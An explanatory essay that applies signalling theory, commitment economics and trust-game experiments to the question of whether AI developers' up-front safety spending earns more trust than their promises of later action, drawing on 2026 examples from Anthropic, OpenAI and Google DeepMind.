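# Do resources committed to AI safety in advance earn more trust than promises of later action?

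## What is being compared, and what trust means here

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make safety commitments so that governments, customers and the public will trust them with a technology the companies themselves describe as risky. Some of these commitments are resources already devoted to safety, and others are statements about what a company will do later. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in the months before December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In February 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that if a model posed risks before sufficient safeguards were ready, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

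What Anthropic did is close to up-front resourcing, meaning money, computing power, staff or time that a developer irreversibly gives to safety before it deploys a system. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models, and safety work can use a lot of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, widened its automatic monitoring of models in August 2026, and the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute the monitored models need to run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

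A later promise is a statement that the developer will act, spend or stop at a future date or once some condition holds. Google DeepMind's sentence is an example, although "may involve" commits the company to very little. It comes from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2026 edition of that policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), starts from the capability levels at which a model could do severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what such policies share compiled by the AI-testing organisation METR, includes conditions for halting deployment and for halting development.

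The clearest form of a promise of later action is the if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described in a 2024 primer. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development for as long as that takes. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that no consumer could easily get that help from it.

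Many commitments combine up-front resources with promises of later action. A promise to spend a fixed share of compute on safety over the coming years names a resource and an amount, as up-front resourcing does, but it remains a promise of later action until the compute arrives. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 had parts of both kinds, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Dozens of staff had moved and more than 100 others were still moving. The company had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, with at least a month of that delay still ahead, and said it might extend the delay if its progress by January fell short.

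A developer that takes its promise seriously can also start spending before the promise's condition is met. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Anthropic has said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its framework's requirements in time. Such hiring is better evidence than the promise itself.

### Three questions to ask of a commitment

Many commitments are mixed, so it helps to ask of each one whether the developer has already spent the resources, whether it can reverse the step, and whether outsiders can verify the commitment.

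A safety measure that a company has already carried out is very different from a mere statement of what it would do later. In August 2026, OpenAI halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems, Help Net Security reported. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave his belief that AI can be built safely as one reason not to stop, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

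| Commitment | Has the developer paid? | Can it reverse the step? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training halt | Yes | No, the two weeks are gone | Mostly through the company's own account |
| Anthropic's transfer of dozens of staff | Yes, for the hours worked so far | Yes, the staff can go back | In part, through staff or visiting evaluators |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Only for the days already past | Yes, for the rest | In part, with a lag |
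| Google DeepMind's 2025 wording on holds | No | Yes, by publishing a new edition | Hardly, since the company decides what its response involves |
| Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop | No | Yes | No, since the condition is the company's own belief |

The staff transfer shows how strict a requirement "irreversibly" is. Nolan reported that Anthropic moved the staff to safety work "indefinitely", which sets no minimum term. Anthropic cannot take back the time they have already spent on that work or whatever they found or fixed, but nothing else about the transfer is irreversible.

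A promise that a developer can rewrite alone binds it only until the next version. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add further protocols, if a model reached its warning thresholds before the protections were ready. Nine months later it changed the wording to "may involve". By April 2026 it had published four versions of the framework in under two years. It had a decent reason to make revisions, since nobody in 2024 knew enough to write good rules for the models of 2026. METR also lists an intention to update among the features that safety policies share.

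A public condition can be hard to check because the company may decide privately whether it has been met. When OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Outsiders may learn that training has resumed, but they cannot observe whether OpenAI has that confidence. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's current policy, similarly criticizes the framework for leaving matters to the company's internal judgment with little accountability to anyone else.

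### Trust and trustworthiness

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Later models of trust kept much of this definition's structure. It is narrower than everyday usage, in which trusting a company can mean liking it, using its products or finding it predictable.

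Predictability is therefore not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, so nobody brings the bad news. Cooperation is not enough either, because people also cooperate when a third party would punish cheating, or when they have no alternative. In *AI and Trust*, a 2025 talk, the security technologist Schneier expected that with AI, people will often have no choice but to entrust themselves to powerful companies. By the 1995 definition that is dependence, not trust, so the number of people who use a chatbot is a poor measure of how many trust its maker.

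Schneier himself used the word differently. He used "social trust" to mean the reliability that laws and security technologies produce among strangers, and he thought it the only kind of trust that makes sense for corporations. Mayer and colleagues would call much of this cooperation, since the good behaviour comes from outside controls. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a commitment that a regulator enforces could leave people safer, and readier to deal with a developer, without making them trust the developer more.

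Mayer and colleagues gave three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a company can be superb at building models and poor at securing them. Committing resources in advance bears most directly on ability, because a developer with no safety staff cannot keep even a sincere promise to fix a dangerous model.

Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Spending that leaves the spender worse off looks like a sign of benevolence, but it is hard to know which spending does. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after it announced its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a sceptic could fairly ask how much the company had given up.

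Integrity means that the other party holds to principles the truster finds acceptable. People judge it from past consistency, from what others report and from the match between words and deeds. Promises of later action let people check that match, but only once they fall due. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to weigh most early in a relationship, before the truster has learned much about the other's benevolence. Most people are probably at that stage with AI developers, so a kept or broken promise could count for a lot. However, the model describes two specific parties in an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, and may not fit a company facing millions of strangers. People also vary in how readily they trust anyone.

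All three grounds are the truster's perceptions. Trustworthiness, in the sense that matters for safety, is whether a party will in fact behave well, whatever others believe. Trust and trustworthiness can therefore differ. Schneier predicted that people would use and trust AI systems that are not trustworthy, and a careful developer that nobody has heard of may earn no trust at all.

The question of whether resources earn more trust than promises has two parts. One is which kind of commitment does more to convince people that a developer will behave well, and the other is which better predicts that it will. A large, well-advertised safety budget might convince many people without changing the developer's conduct, while a dull contract clause enforced by an auditor might improve conduct a great deal even if it convinces no one. Developers have an obvious interest in being believed, but everyone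 exposed to their systems has more reason to care about how they behave.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Outsiders struggle to judge whether to trust a developer because they can't see what it sees. The developer knows what it intends, how hard it tested a model and what the tests found, while outsiders know only what it publishes and what leaks. Reassuring test results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Carnegie Endowment explained that a model that seems to lack a dangerous capability may show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it more tools. A reassuring result therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and a company that has promised to stop if the result is bad has a motive not to try very hard.

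Full disclosure is also difficult, because the information needed to prove a developer harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, as the AI policy researcher Brundage pointed out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Even cars, a much narrower technology, proved hard to verify in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Brundage still saw some hope. Inspectors routinely visit chemical factories to confirm that nobody is making weapons there, without giving away trade secrets. Neutral auditors could likewise vouch for a developer's claim without publishing the evidence for it.

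Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to something like this, with outside evaluators who work inside the company and have access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the access so far falls short of the promise because even a well-meaning laboratory has intellectual property to hide, which is the obstacle Brundage described.

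Outsiders have to use what a developer says and does to infer what they cannot see. A statement is cheap talk if the developer loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. A careless developer can make such a statement as easily as a careful one, so it gives listeners little reason to change their minds. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the sender because an insincere sender would lose too much by doing it.

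Up-front resources and later promises correspond only loosely to costly signals and cheap talk. A safety team costs real money, but it reveals little about who is careful if a rich and careless company can afford one as easily as a careful company can. A promise that a court would enforce with a heavy penalty is not cheap talk, even though the developer has paid nothing yet. How much a commitment reveals depends on the difference in what it would cost sincere and insincere developers, and signalling theory, a branch of economics, provides a way to calculate how large that difference has to be.

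### What the evidence can show

Evidence on belief and evidence on conduct mostly come from different sources. Formal signalling models connect the two by using the costs to predict what careful and careless developers would do and what a rational observer should conclude. They contain no data on whether real people reason that way, but experiments provide some. Researchers can randomly assign some participants to make a promise and others to pay first, then measure how much people trust them and whether they keep their word. Random assignment makes experiments the best evidence on cause and effect, although the stakes are small and the participants are usually strangers who will never meet again.

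Evidence from lending involves real money and long records. Lenders' terms reflect what they believe about a borrower, and repayment shows how the borrower behaved. But borrowers who pledge an asset differ in other ways from those who do not, so it is hard to tell whether the pledge itself affected the terms or repayment. Pledges in other industries raise the same problem, since companies choose which pledges to make and tend to choose ones that suit them.

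The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence of how they behave, but it covers few companies and few years, and a promise to stop in the face of danger is not tested until the danger appears. Opinion surveys show only what people believe. Many respondents will not know what a given company has spent or promised, and answering a pollster exposes nobody to harm, so the answers are a rough measure of trust in the sense used here.

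## What signalling theory predicts

Signalling theory began with a problem in hiring. An employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has reason to claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) concluded that something applicants choose, such as how much education to get, can give the employer reliable information only if it costs productive people less than it costs unproductive ones. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same pay scale, choose the same amount of education and look identical to the employer.

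Spence illustrated this with a numerical example. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A level of education *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises pay by 1. Less productive workers won't reach for a threshold above 1, and more productive workers will reach for any threshold below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education in this example makes nobody better at the job. The employer finds that the workers it hires are as productive as it expected, so it keeps using the rule.

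Economists call it separation when good and bad senders act differently, so observers can tell them apart. If everyone sends the same signal, the outcome is pooling, and observers learn nothing from the signal.

### How much a developer would have to spend

The same reasoning applies to a developer that spends on safety to win trust. Suppose that the public's trust is worth 100 to any developer, and that the public trusts only developers that have spent 120 on safety before deployment. (The numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.) A careless developer values only the trust, so it would lose 20 by spending the 120 and chooses not to. A careful developer also values safety for its own sake. If it counts 60% of the spending, or 72, as worth having anyway, its net cost is 48 and it gains 52. Only the careful developer spends, so the public can tell the two apart. Spence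 allowed for private benefits of this kind in a footnote, where he wrote that any other return to education, such as enjoying it, should count alongside the wage.

In general, the careless developer won't spend if the amount exceeds the value of trust, and the careful one will if 40% of the amount is less than that value. If trust is worth 100, any amount between 100 and 250 separates them. A higher amount within that range gives observers no more information and reduces the careful developer's gain, which is only 4 at 240. Spence found the same waste in hiring, where a higher threshold hurts the productive group and helps nobody. Safety spending is less wasteful than education in his example, since the extra money may improve safety.

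Now suppose trust is worth 1,000. By spending 120, the careless developer gains 880 and the careful one gains 952, so both spend it and the public cannot tell which is careful. The amount needed to separate them rises to between 1,000 and 2,500. Outsiders may therefore learn very little from a safety budget that looks enormous to them if trust is worth far more to the company. Each developer has still done 120 worth of safety work, which may make its systems safer, but this does not help the public predict what either will do next.

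The public can interpret the spending only if it knows roughly what trust is worth to the developer, and it usually doesn't. *No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of how firms signal product quality, describes this as perhaps the greatest criticism of signalling models. The models assume that buyers cannot judge a product before buying it but somehow know the seller's margins and market share.

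Separation also fails if the careless developer recovers enough of its safety spending commercially. Suppose it recovers 30% of the 120 because the same work makes its product more reliable. Its net cost falls to 84, so it now gains 16 by copying the careful developer, which would have to spend about 143 to distinguish itself. If the careless developer recovered 60%, as the careful one does, no amount of spending would separate them.

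In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) made a similar point about research that gets AI models to follow their written specifications. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so its value as a signal depends on how much they would have spent on it by default. By this reasoning, holding back a finished model is a stronger signal than an equally expensive project that also improves the product.

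A careful developer may also be unable to afford the amount that would separate it from careless ones. Rosenstock (2023) wrote in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company can send signals that take few resources without changing its behaviour much, while signals that take many may be incompatible with competitive success. If the separating amount is 120, a careful company with 100 in the bank cannot spend it, however much it cares. If a richer and less careful rival can, the public may end up rewarding wealth rather than care.

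### Paying now and paying on failure

Spence's workers pay for their education before anyone hires them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) showed that leaders in a crisis have two ways to make a rival state take a threat seriously. They can likewise sink costs in advance, for instance by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making the threat in public, so that voters at home will punish them, but only if they back down.

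In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands, because a leader who follows through never incurs the penalty. But tying hands also raises the risk of war in the model. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a heavy penalty for departing from a safety rule that later turned out to be bad. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

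Sunk costs and tied hands differ in their effect on the leader's later choice, as well as in when the leader pays. Money already spent is gone whether the leader fights or gives way, so it doesn't affect that choice, while tying hands makes one option less attractive. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, therefore treated sinking costs as signalling, which changes what observers believe about the sender, and tying hands as commitment, which changes what the sender will later want to do. Scholars of international relations had often confused the two mechanisms.

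Kirmani and Rao made much the same distinction in marketing, between signals that cost the firm money whether or not its claims are true and signals that cost it money only if its claims are false. Advertising, brand-building and low introductory prices belong to the first group, and warranties and money-back guarantees to the second. A warranty costs nothing when the firm offers it, but it can still be informative, because a firm whose products break often will pay for more repairs than a firm whose products last.

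In Kirmani and Rao's explanation of advertising, a firm with a good product recovers the expense from customers who come back, while a firm with a bad product sells to each customer only once. Suppose the public would discover an AI developer's carelessness after a year. Trust would then be worth 100 to a careless developer and, over three years, 300 to a careful one. Only the careful developer would gain from spending between 100 and 300 to earn that trust, so spending that much would distinguish it from the careless one even if neither valued safety.

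Signals can separate safe developers from unsafe ones in this way only if the public eventually learns which were safe. Kirmani and Rao warned that signals are unlikely to work for goods whose quality stays unclear even after use, and AI safety may often be such a good. If a model causes no disaster in its first year, the public may not be able to tell whether the model was safe or its developer was lucky.

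A warranty works as a signal only if someone can enforce it, so one from a fly-by-night firm in a country without effective courts signals nothing. Customers must also be able to notice when the product fails early. Kirmani and Rao gave the example of a light bulb with a 1,000-hour warranty, which is of little use because hardly anyone counts the hours.

### The arithmetic of a promise

Suppose the developer promises to do the safety work later instead of spending 120 on it now. A careless developer saves 120 by breaking the promise, so it will keep the promise if the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the penalty) is at least 120. With a penalty of 400 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 200 and the careless developer does the work. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 80 and it breaks the promise. The penalty would then have to rise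 to 600 for it to do the work.

A smaller expected penalty is enough to make the careful developer keep its promise. Breaking the promise would save it the same 120, but it would lose safety that it values at 72. Its net gain would be 48, so it keeps the promise once the expected penalty reaches 48.

The main attraction of the penalty is that a developer that keeps its word never pays it. A promise can cost even less if it is conditional. If the developer promises to do the work only when tests reveal a danger, and this happens one time in ten, the promise costs it 12 on average, compared with 120 for spending in advance. The public is no worse off if the tests are good and the developer reports the results honestly.

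The table shows what the developers would do at different expected penalties, assuming that a developer receives the full value of trust when it makes the promise and that the penalty includes any later loss of trust.

| Expected penalty for breaking the promise | Trust worth 100 | Trust worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 48 | Both promise and both break it | Both promise and both break it |
| 48 to 100 | Both promise, and only the careful one keeps it | Both promise, and only the careful one keeps it |
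| 100 to 120 | Only the careful one promises, and it keeps its word | Both promise, and only the careful one keeps it |
| Above 120 | Only the careful one promises, and it keeps its word | Both promise and both keep it |

When trust is worth 100, a large enough penalty for breaking a promise distinguishes the careful developer from the careless one, as spending does. The careless developer would lose by either keeping or breaking the promise, so it doesn't make one. When trust is worth 1,000, both developers make the promise whatever the penalty, so the promise doesn't show which one is careful. But if the penalty is above 120, both do the safety work. For people exposed to the systems, this is as good as knowing which developer is careful, at least as far as the promised work goes.

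More valuable trust therefore gives a careless developer more reason to copy any fixed amount of spending, but it can also make a promise stronger, because the developer has more to lose by breaking it. If a developer caught breaking a promise would lose the whole 1,000 that trust is worth, a 12% chance of detection is enough to make even the careless one keep a promise that costs 120. If trust is worth only 100, losing it is too small a penalty even when detection is certain.

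Timing can undo this advantage. If a developer has already collected 900 of the 1,000 when the promise falls due, it has only 100 left to lose, so the careless developer will break the promise to gain the 120. A promise backed only by reputation is therefore weakest once the developer has got most of what it wanted from being trusted.

### Why sincere promises can fail

The careful developer in the example also breaks its promise if the expected penalty is below 48. It may have meant the promise when it made it, because it stood to gain 100 in trust for a net cost of 48. By the due date it already has the 100, so keeping the promise would bring a net cost of 48 and nothing more in return.

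Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its author when it is made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can affect even a well-informed government that wants only the public good. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government wants people to believe that it will never pay for dams there, but everyone can see that protecting the houses will be sensible once they exist. People therefore build houses, and the government builds the dams.

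Patents have the same structure. The promise of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely. A government that always did what was best at the moment would cancel each patent as soon as the invention was made, and inventors would stop trusting the promise.

In Kydland and Prescott's formal model, people's decisions today depend partly on the policy they expect tomorrow. A government choosing both policies in advance takes that influence into account. When tomorrow arrives, people have already made today's decisions, so the government no longer considers its influence on them and picks a different policy. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this can happen even when the government considers the whole future every time it decides. It happens because no mechanism makes later policymakers count the effect that expectations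 of their choices had on earlier decisions.

Discretion can leave a government worse off. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect. A government free to choose its policy each year is tempted to push inflation above expectations, but people anticipate this, so the country gets high inflation and unemployment doesn't fall. A government forced to keep prices stable would do better.

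An AI developer that promises to stop if its models become dangerous is in a similar position. The promise helps the developer while regulators and customers are deciding whether to trust it. By the time the danger appears, the developer already has licences, customers and investors, and would only lose by stopping. Outsiders who understand this will discount the promise even if they believe the people making it are sincere. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to want a penalty it cannot escape, because without one it may not get the 100.

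One way to create such a penalty is to hand over something valuable. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called such a pledge a hostage. He argued that credible commitments, like credible threats, appear mainly alongside irreversible and specialised investments. Investments that support a threat are meant to gain an advantage over a rival, while those that support a commitment are meant to protect a relationship that benefits both sides.

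Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, set out the simplest version as a game. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. The second player gains more by abusing it, so a sensible first player withholds trust, and both lose the benefits of dealing with each other. The second player can solve this problem by first pledging something that it will lose if it abuses the trust, provided the pledge is worth more to it than the extra gain from abuse. Models of collateral in lending use similar logic.

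In the running example, the careless developer would need to deposit at least 120 if the public were certain to detect a breach, and at least 240 if the chance of detection were one in two. A developer that keeps its word gets the deposit back, so it loses only the use of the money in the meantime. When trust is worth 1,000, a deposit of 240 can secure the promised work, while spending in advance would have to exceed 1,000 just to show which developers are careful.

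Raub separated three effects that a hostage can have. It can bind the person who posts it, compensate the victim of a breach, and reveal that the poster had little intention of cheating. A hostage can have some of these effects without the others. Raub's example is an employee whose new employer pays for expensive training. If the employee buys a house near the job, leaving becomes costly, but the employer gets nothing if the employee leaves anyway. If the employee instead agrees to repay the training costs on leaving, the agreement both binds the employee and compensates the employer. An AI developer's deposit would help the victims of a breach more if it were paid to them than if it were destroyed, but the prospect of payment would also give people a reason to allege breaches that had not happened.

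The simple game leaves out bad luck. An employee may leave because of illness, and a careful developer's model may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. If outsiders cannot tell bad luck from a broken promise, even careful developers risk losing their deposits and will hesitate to post large ones.

### When spending changes later conduct

Sunk spending has the opposite weakness to a promise. The developer has certainly paid, but the payment does not oblige it to do anything afterwards. Suppose the careful developer has spent its 120 and separated itself from the careless one. A year later it faces a new safety step that costs another 120, which it values at 72. It cannot recover the earlier spending either way, so it comes out 48 ahead by skipping the step. The public would be wrong to expect the developer to take this step unprompted, even though it was right to think the developer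 more careful than its rival.

The result changes if the early spending makes later safety measures cheaper. Suppose the first 120 paid for test facilities and trained staff, which cut the cost of the new step from 120 to 50. The careful developer now takes the step without outside pressure, because it values the step at 72. The careless developer would take it under an expected penalty of 50, down from 120. Such spending is both a signal and a partial commitment, so what a safety budget buys matters a good deal.

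*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that a government must pay for troop mobilisation whatever happens, but that the mobilised troops also make it more likely to win a war. Bluffing is possible in the paper's model, which includes both effects, but not in models with only sunk costs or only tied hands. Observers of an AI developer should perhaps expect bluffing too. A developer may build an impressive test centre that really would make caution cheaper, and still not intend to be cautious.

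In theory, then, promises work better than advance spending where outsiders can see a breach and someone will punish it. A careful developer spends nothing extra, and the threat of punishment makes a careless one behave well too. Where outsiders cannot detect a breach, or nobody will act on it, the expected penalty is close to zero, so a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one. Advance spending is then the better signal, provided that it is large compared with the value of trust and that a careless developer would not have wanted to do it anyway.

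Neither advance spending nor a promise of later action works if outsiders see nothing. For example, they cannot detect a breach of OpenAI's promise to resume training only once it was confident in its safeguards. Outsiders also need some way to check spending, because a company can move existing engineers into a department with "safety" in its name and report a larger safety budget.

According to Kirmani and Rao, signals suit cases in which a seller's quality is fixed and hidden. If the seller can change its quality from one sale to the next, buyers need to give it incentives to keep quality up. An AI company's carefulness is probably partly fixed and partly changeable, since its habits and expertise change slowly but its willingness to delay a profitable product can change quickly. This is a reason to want penalties for broken promises even when a developer has already spent heavily on safety.

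### Four kinds of cost in AI

A signal's cost can fall due now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the sender does afterwards. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) combines these possibilities and adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are those the sender will bear in future whatever it does. Reducible costs are those it bears now but can partly recover by keeping its word. Quek gives the example of a government that builds bomb shelters before a possible war, which will reduce its losses if it fights as it threatened to.

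*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements for algorithms |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; policy statements; votes in international bodies |
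| Instalment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools to account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers part by keeping its word | Investments in more interpretable models; commitments to help develop AI investment standards |

The examples are useful, but some fit their category only under certain conditions. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if someone will punish it for not testing. Otherwise it is cheap talk. An interpretable model (one whose workings people can understand) may recover its cost through easier debugging, but a careless developer would benefit from that saving too. CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if it backs down or fails to deliver. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not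 it follows through.

Many safety commitments by AI companies take the form of instalment costs. In Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, for example, the staff's future hours are instalments that the company could stop providing. Quek distinguished between inescapable and escapable instalments. The upkeep of a military base is inescapable if the base would cost more to dismantle than to keep. Escapable instalments are open to time inconsistency, so the sender may need to tie its hands before anyone will rely on them. Instalments can be large. Quek estimated the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year, compared with $384 million for building the weapons storage at existing airbases.

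One of CSET's three case studies is about how private companies signal around the release of large language models. The brief warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and it noted the same conflict between openness and security that Brundage described.

### When the stakes grow

Patell and Guest examined a much harder case than a company seeking public trust. They asked how the United States, if it acquired very powerful AI first, could convince rival states that it would not use it to threaten their survival. They identified two difficulties for costly signals. The power shift problem is that a cost that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a restrained government may give way to an aggressive one, or may itself change once it has the power to dominate.

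Sunk costs are poor signals in this setting. Both restrained and aggressive governments want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one has more to gain because it also expects to use its advantage later. It would therefore spend at least as much on the signal, which reverses Spence's condition. The same could happen among AI developers if trust were worth more to the careless ones. If a careless developer could earn 150 by using the public's trust to deploy faster, it would be willing to spend 120 to copy a careful developer that earned 100 from that trust.

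Public promises may also lack credibility, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit, and foreign governments may have lost their means of retaliation. Patell and Guest were more optimistic about reducible costs, such as assets held by a third party that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. But the United States could wait until it got the assets back and then attack, or use its new power to seize them. A deposit small enough to be politically acceptable might also be too small to matter. One of their suggestions is to keep many AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its word, so the deposit would never have to end.

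Another proposal is to remove the option to break the promise, for example by building AI systems that cannot or will not help attack other countries. This would make penalties unnecessary, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to verify that no secret system lacked the restriction.

These arguments concern states and assume a power so great that its owner might escape all retaliation. Patell and Guest thought the task much easier if rivals doubt that such power is possible or that the United States would misuse it. An AI company in 2026 still answers to courts, customers and its own government, so penalties can still deter it to some extent. But the power shift problem also applies to companies. If a breach has an even chance of being detected, a fixed fine of 400 deters one that would gain the company 120, but not one that would gain it 1,200.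 Type shift is also familiar in business, since a new chief executive or owner may not share the values that earlier spending revealed.

### Promises between competitors

So far the developer has faced only an audience, but AI developers also race against one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race. In each round, two developers choose whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but a developer that has skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

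Whether it is best to take precautions depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster a developer moves without them. If a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast, the formulas of Han and colleagues give three ranges. Above a risk of about 78%, developers choose safety voluntarily. Below about 33%, they skip precautions and are better off as a group for doing so. Between those figures, they would be better off as a group if everyone took precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them. A regulator that punished all risk-taking would help in this middle range and do harm in the low-risk one, and early in a technology's development it may not know which range applies.

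Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety. The agreement holds only if both sides join, and a developer that joins and then skips precautions faces a penalty that slows it down, imposed by either the other developer or an outside institution. A developer that openly refuses to join faces no penalty. In the model, some developers promise and cheat, others keep their promises but don't punish cheats, and developers copy successful strategies. With sanctions in place, voluntary promises produced much more safe behaviour in the middle range than punishment alone did, and they left developers free to take risks where the risk was low. Han and colleagues found beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race they considered.

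The model supports promises only under favourable conditions. If a developer breaks its promise and skips precautions, its rival or the institution knows and can penalise it in later rounds. Han and colleagues also count a disaster as a loss only to the developer that caused it. Including harm to the public would have narrowed the range in which risk-taking is acceptable and made letting developers opt out look less attractive.

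*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing laboratories that each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down. Because the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence can make matters worse by undermining trust in whatever the laboratories share. A warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

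## Experiments on promises, deposits and paid signals

Much of the laboratory evidence on trust comes from the trust game, in which one person decides whether to risk money on another's good behaviour. Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, used a simple version. An investor has 2 points, each worth £1, and can keep them or hand them to a trustee. If the investor hands them over, they quadruple to 8, and the trustee either splits the 8 evenly or keeps them all. Handing over the points is trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because it makes the investor vulnerable to the trustee, and splitting the proceeds is trustworthy behaviour.

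As in Raub's simple game, an investor who expects the trustee to care only about money keeps the 2 points, and the players lose the chance to end up with 4 each. Investing earns the investor more than 2 points on average only if trustees split more than half the time, since a 50% chance of 4 points averages 2.

Real players behave better than this, but investors still lose points on average when they trust. Bracht and Feltovich recruited 288 people, mostly undergraduates at University College London and Exeter University. In the first five rounds, investors handed over their points 54% of the time, and trustees split the proceeds in 36% of those cases. For every 2 points handed over, investors got back 1.44 on average.

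A promise, deposit or gift might make investors more willing to hand over their points, trustees more willing to split, or both. If it encourages investors without changing what trustees do, more investors will hand over their points and lose points on average.

### Bare promises

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested whether an unenforceable promise has any effect. They had 460 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each play a trust game once. If the investor stayed out, both players got $5. If the investor went in, the trustee could either take $14 and leave the investor nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the investor nothing on a 1 and $12 on any other number.

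Because of the die, an investor who ends up with nothing never learns whether the trustee took the $14 or behaved well and was unlucky. A trustee who breaks a promise in this game faces no penalty and isn't found out, so in theory a promise should be worthless.

Without messages, 56% of investors went in and 44% of trustees chose to roll. When trustees could first send the investor a written note, those shares rose to 74% and 67%. In another version, both players got $7 if the investor stayed out, which made going in less attractive. There, notes from trustees raised the share of investors going in from 23% to 47% and the share of trustees rolling from 25% to 49%. Notes from investors to trustees had no significant effect.

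Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted the trustees' notes by whether they contained a promise to roll. Of the 48 trustees who promised, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. Investors who received a promise went in 79% of the time, compared with 37% for the others. Going in after a promise returned about $7.50 on average in the $5 version and $8.30 in the $7 version, more than staying out did in either version.

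Trustees decided for themselves whether to promise, so part of this gap reflects which trustees chose to do so. In the $7 version, only 16% of the trustees who made no promise rolled, compared with 25% when nobody could write. Many of the honest trustees had probably joined the group that promised, so cheap talk partly separated them from the rest. But being able to promise must have changed some trustees' behaviour too, because the overall rate of rolling nearly doubled when trustees could write.

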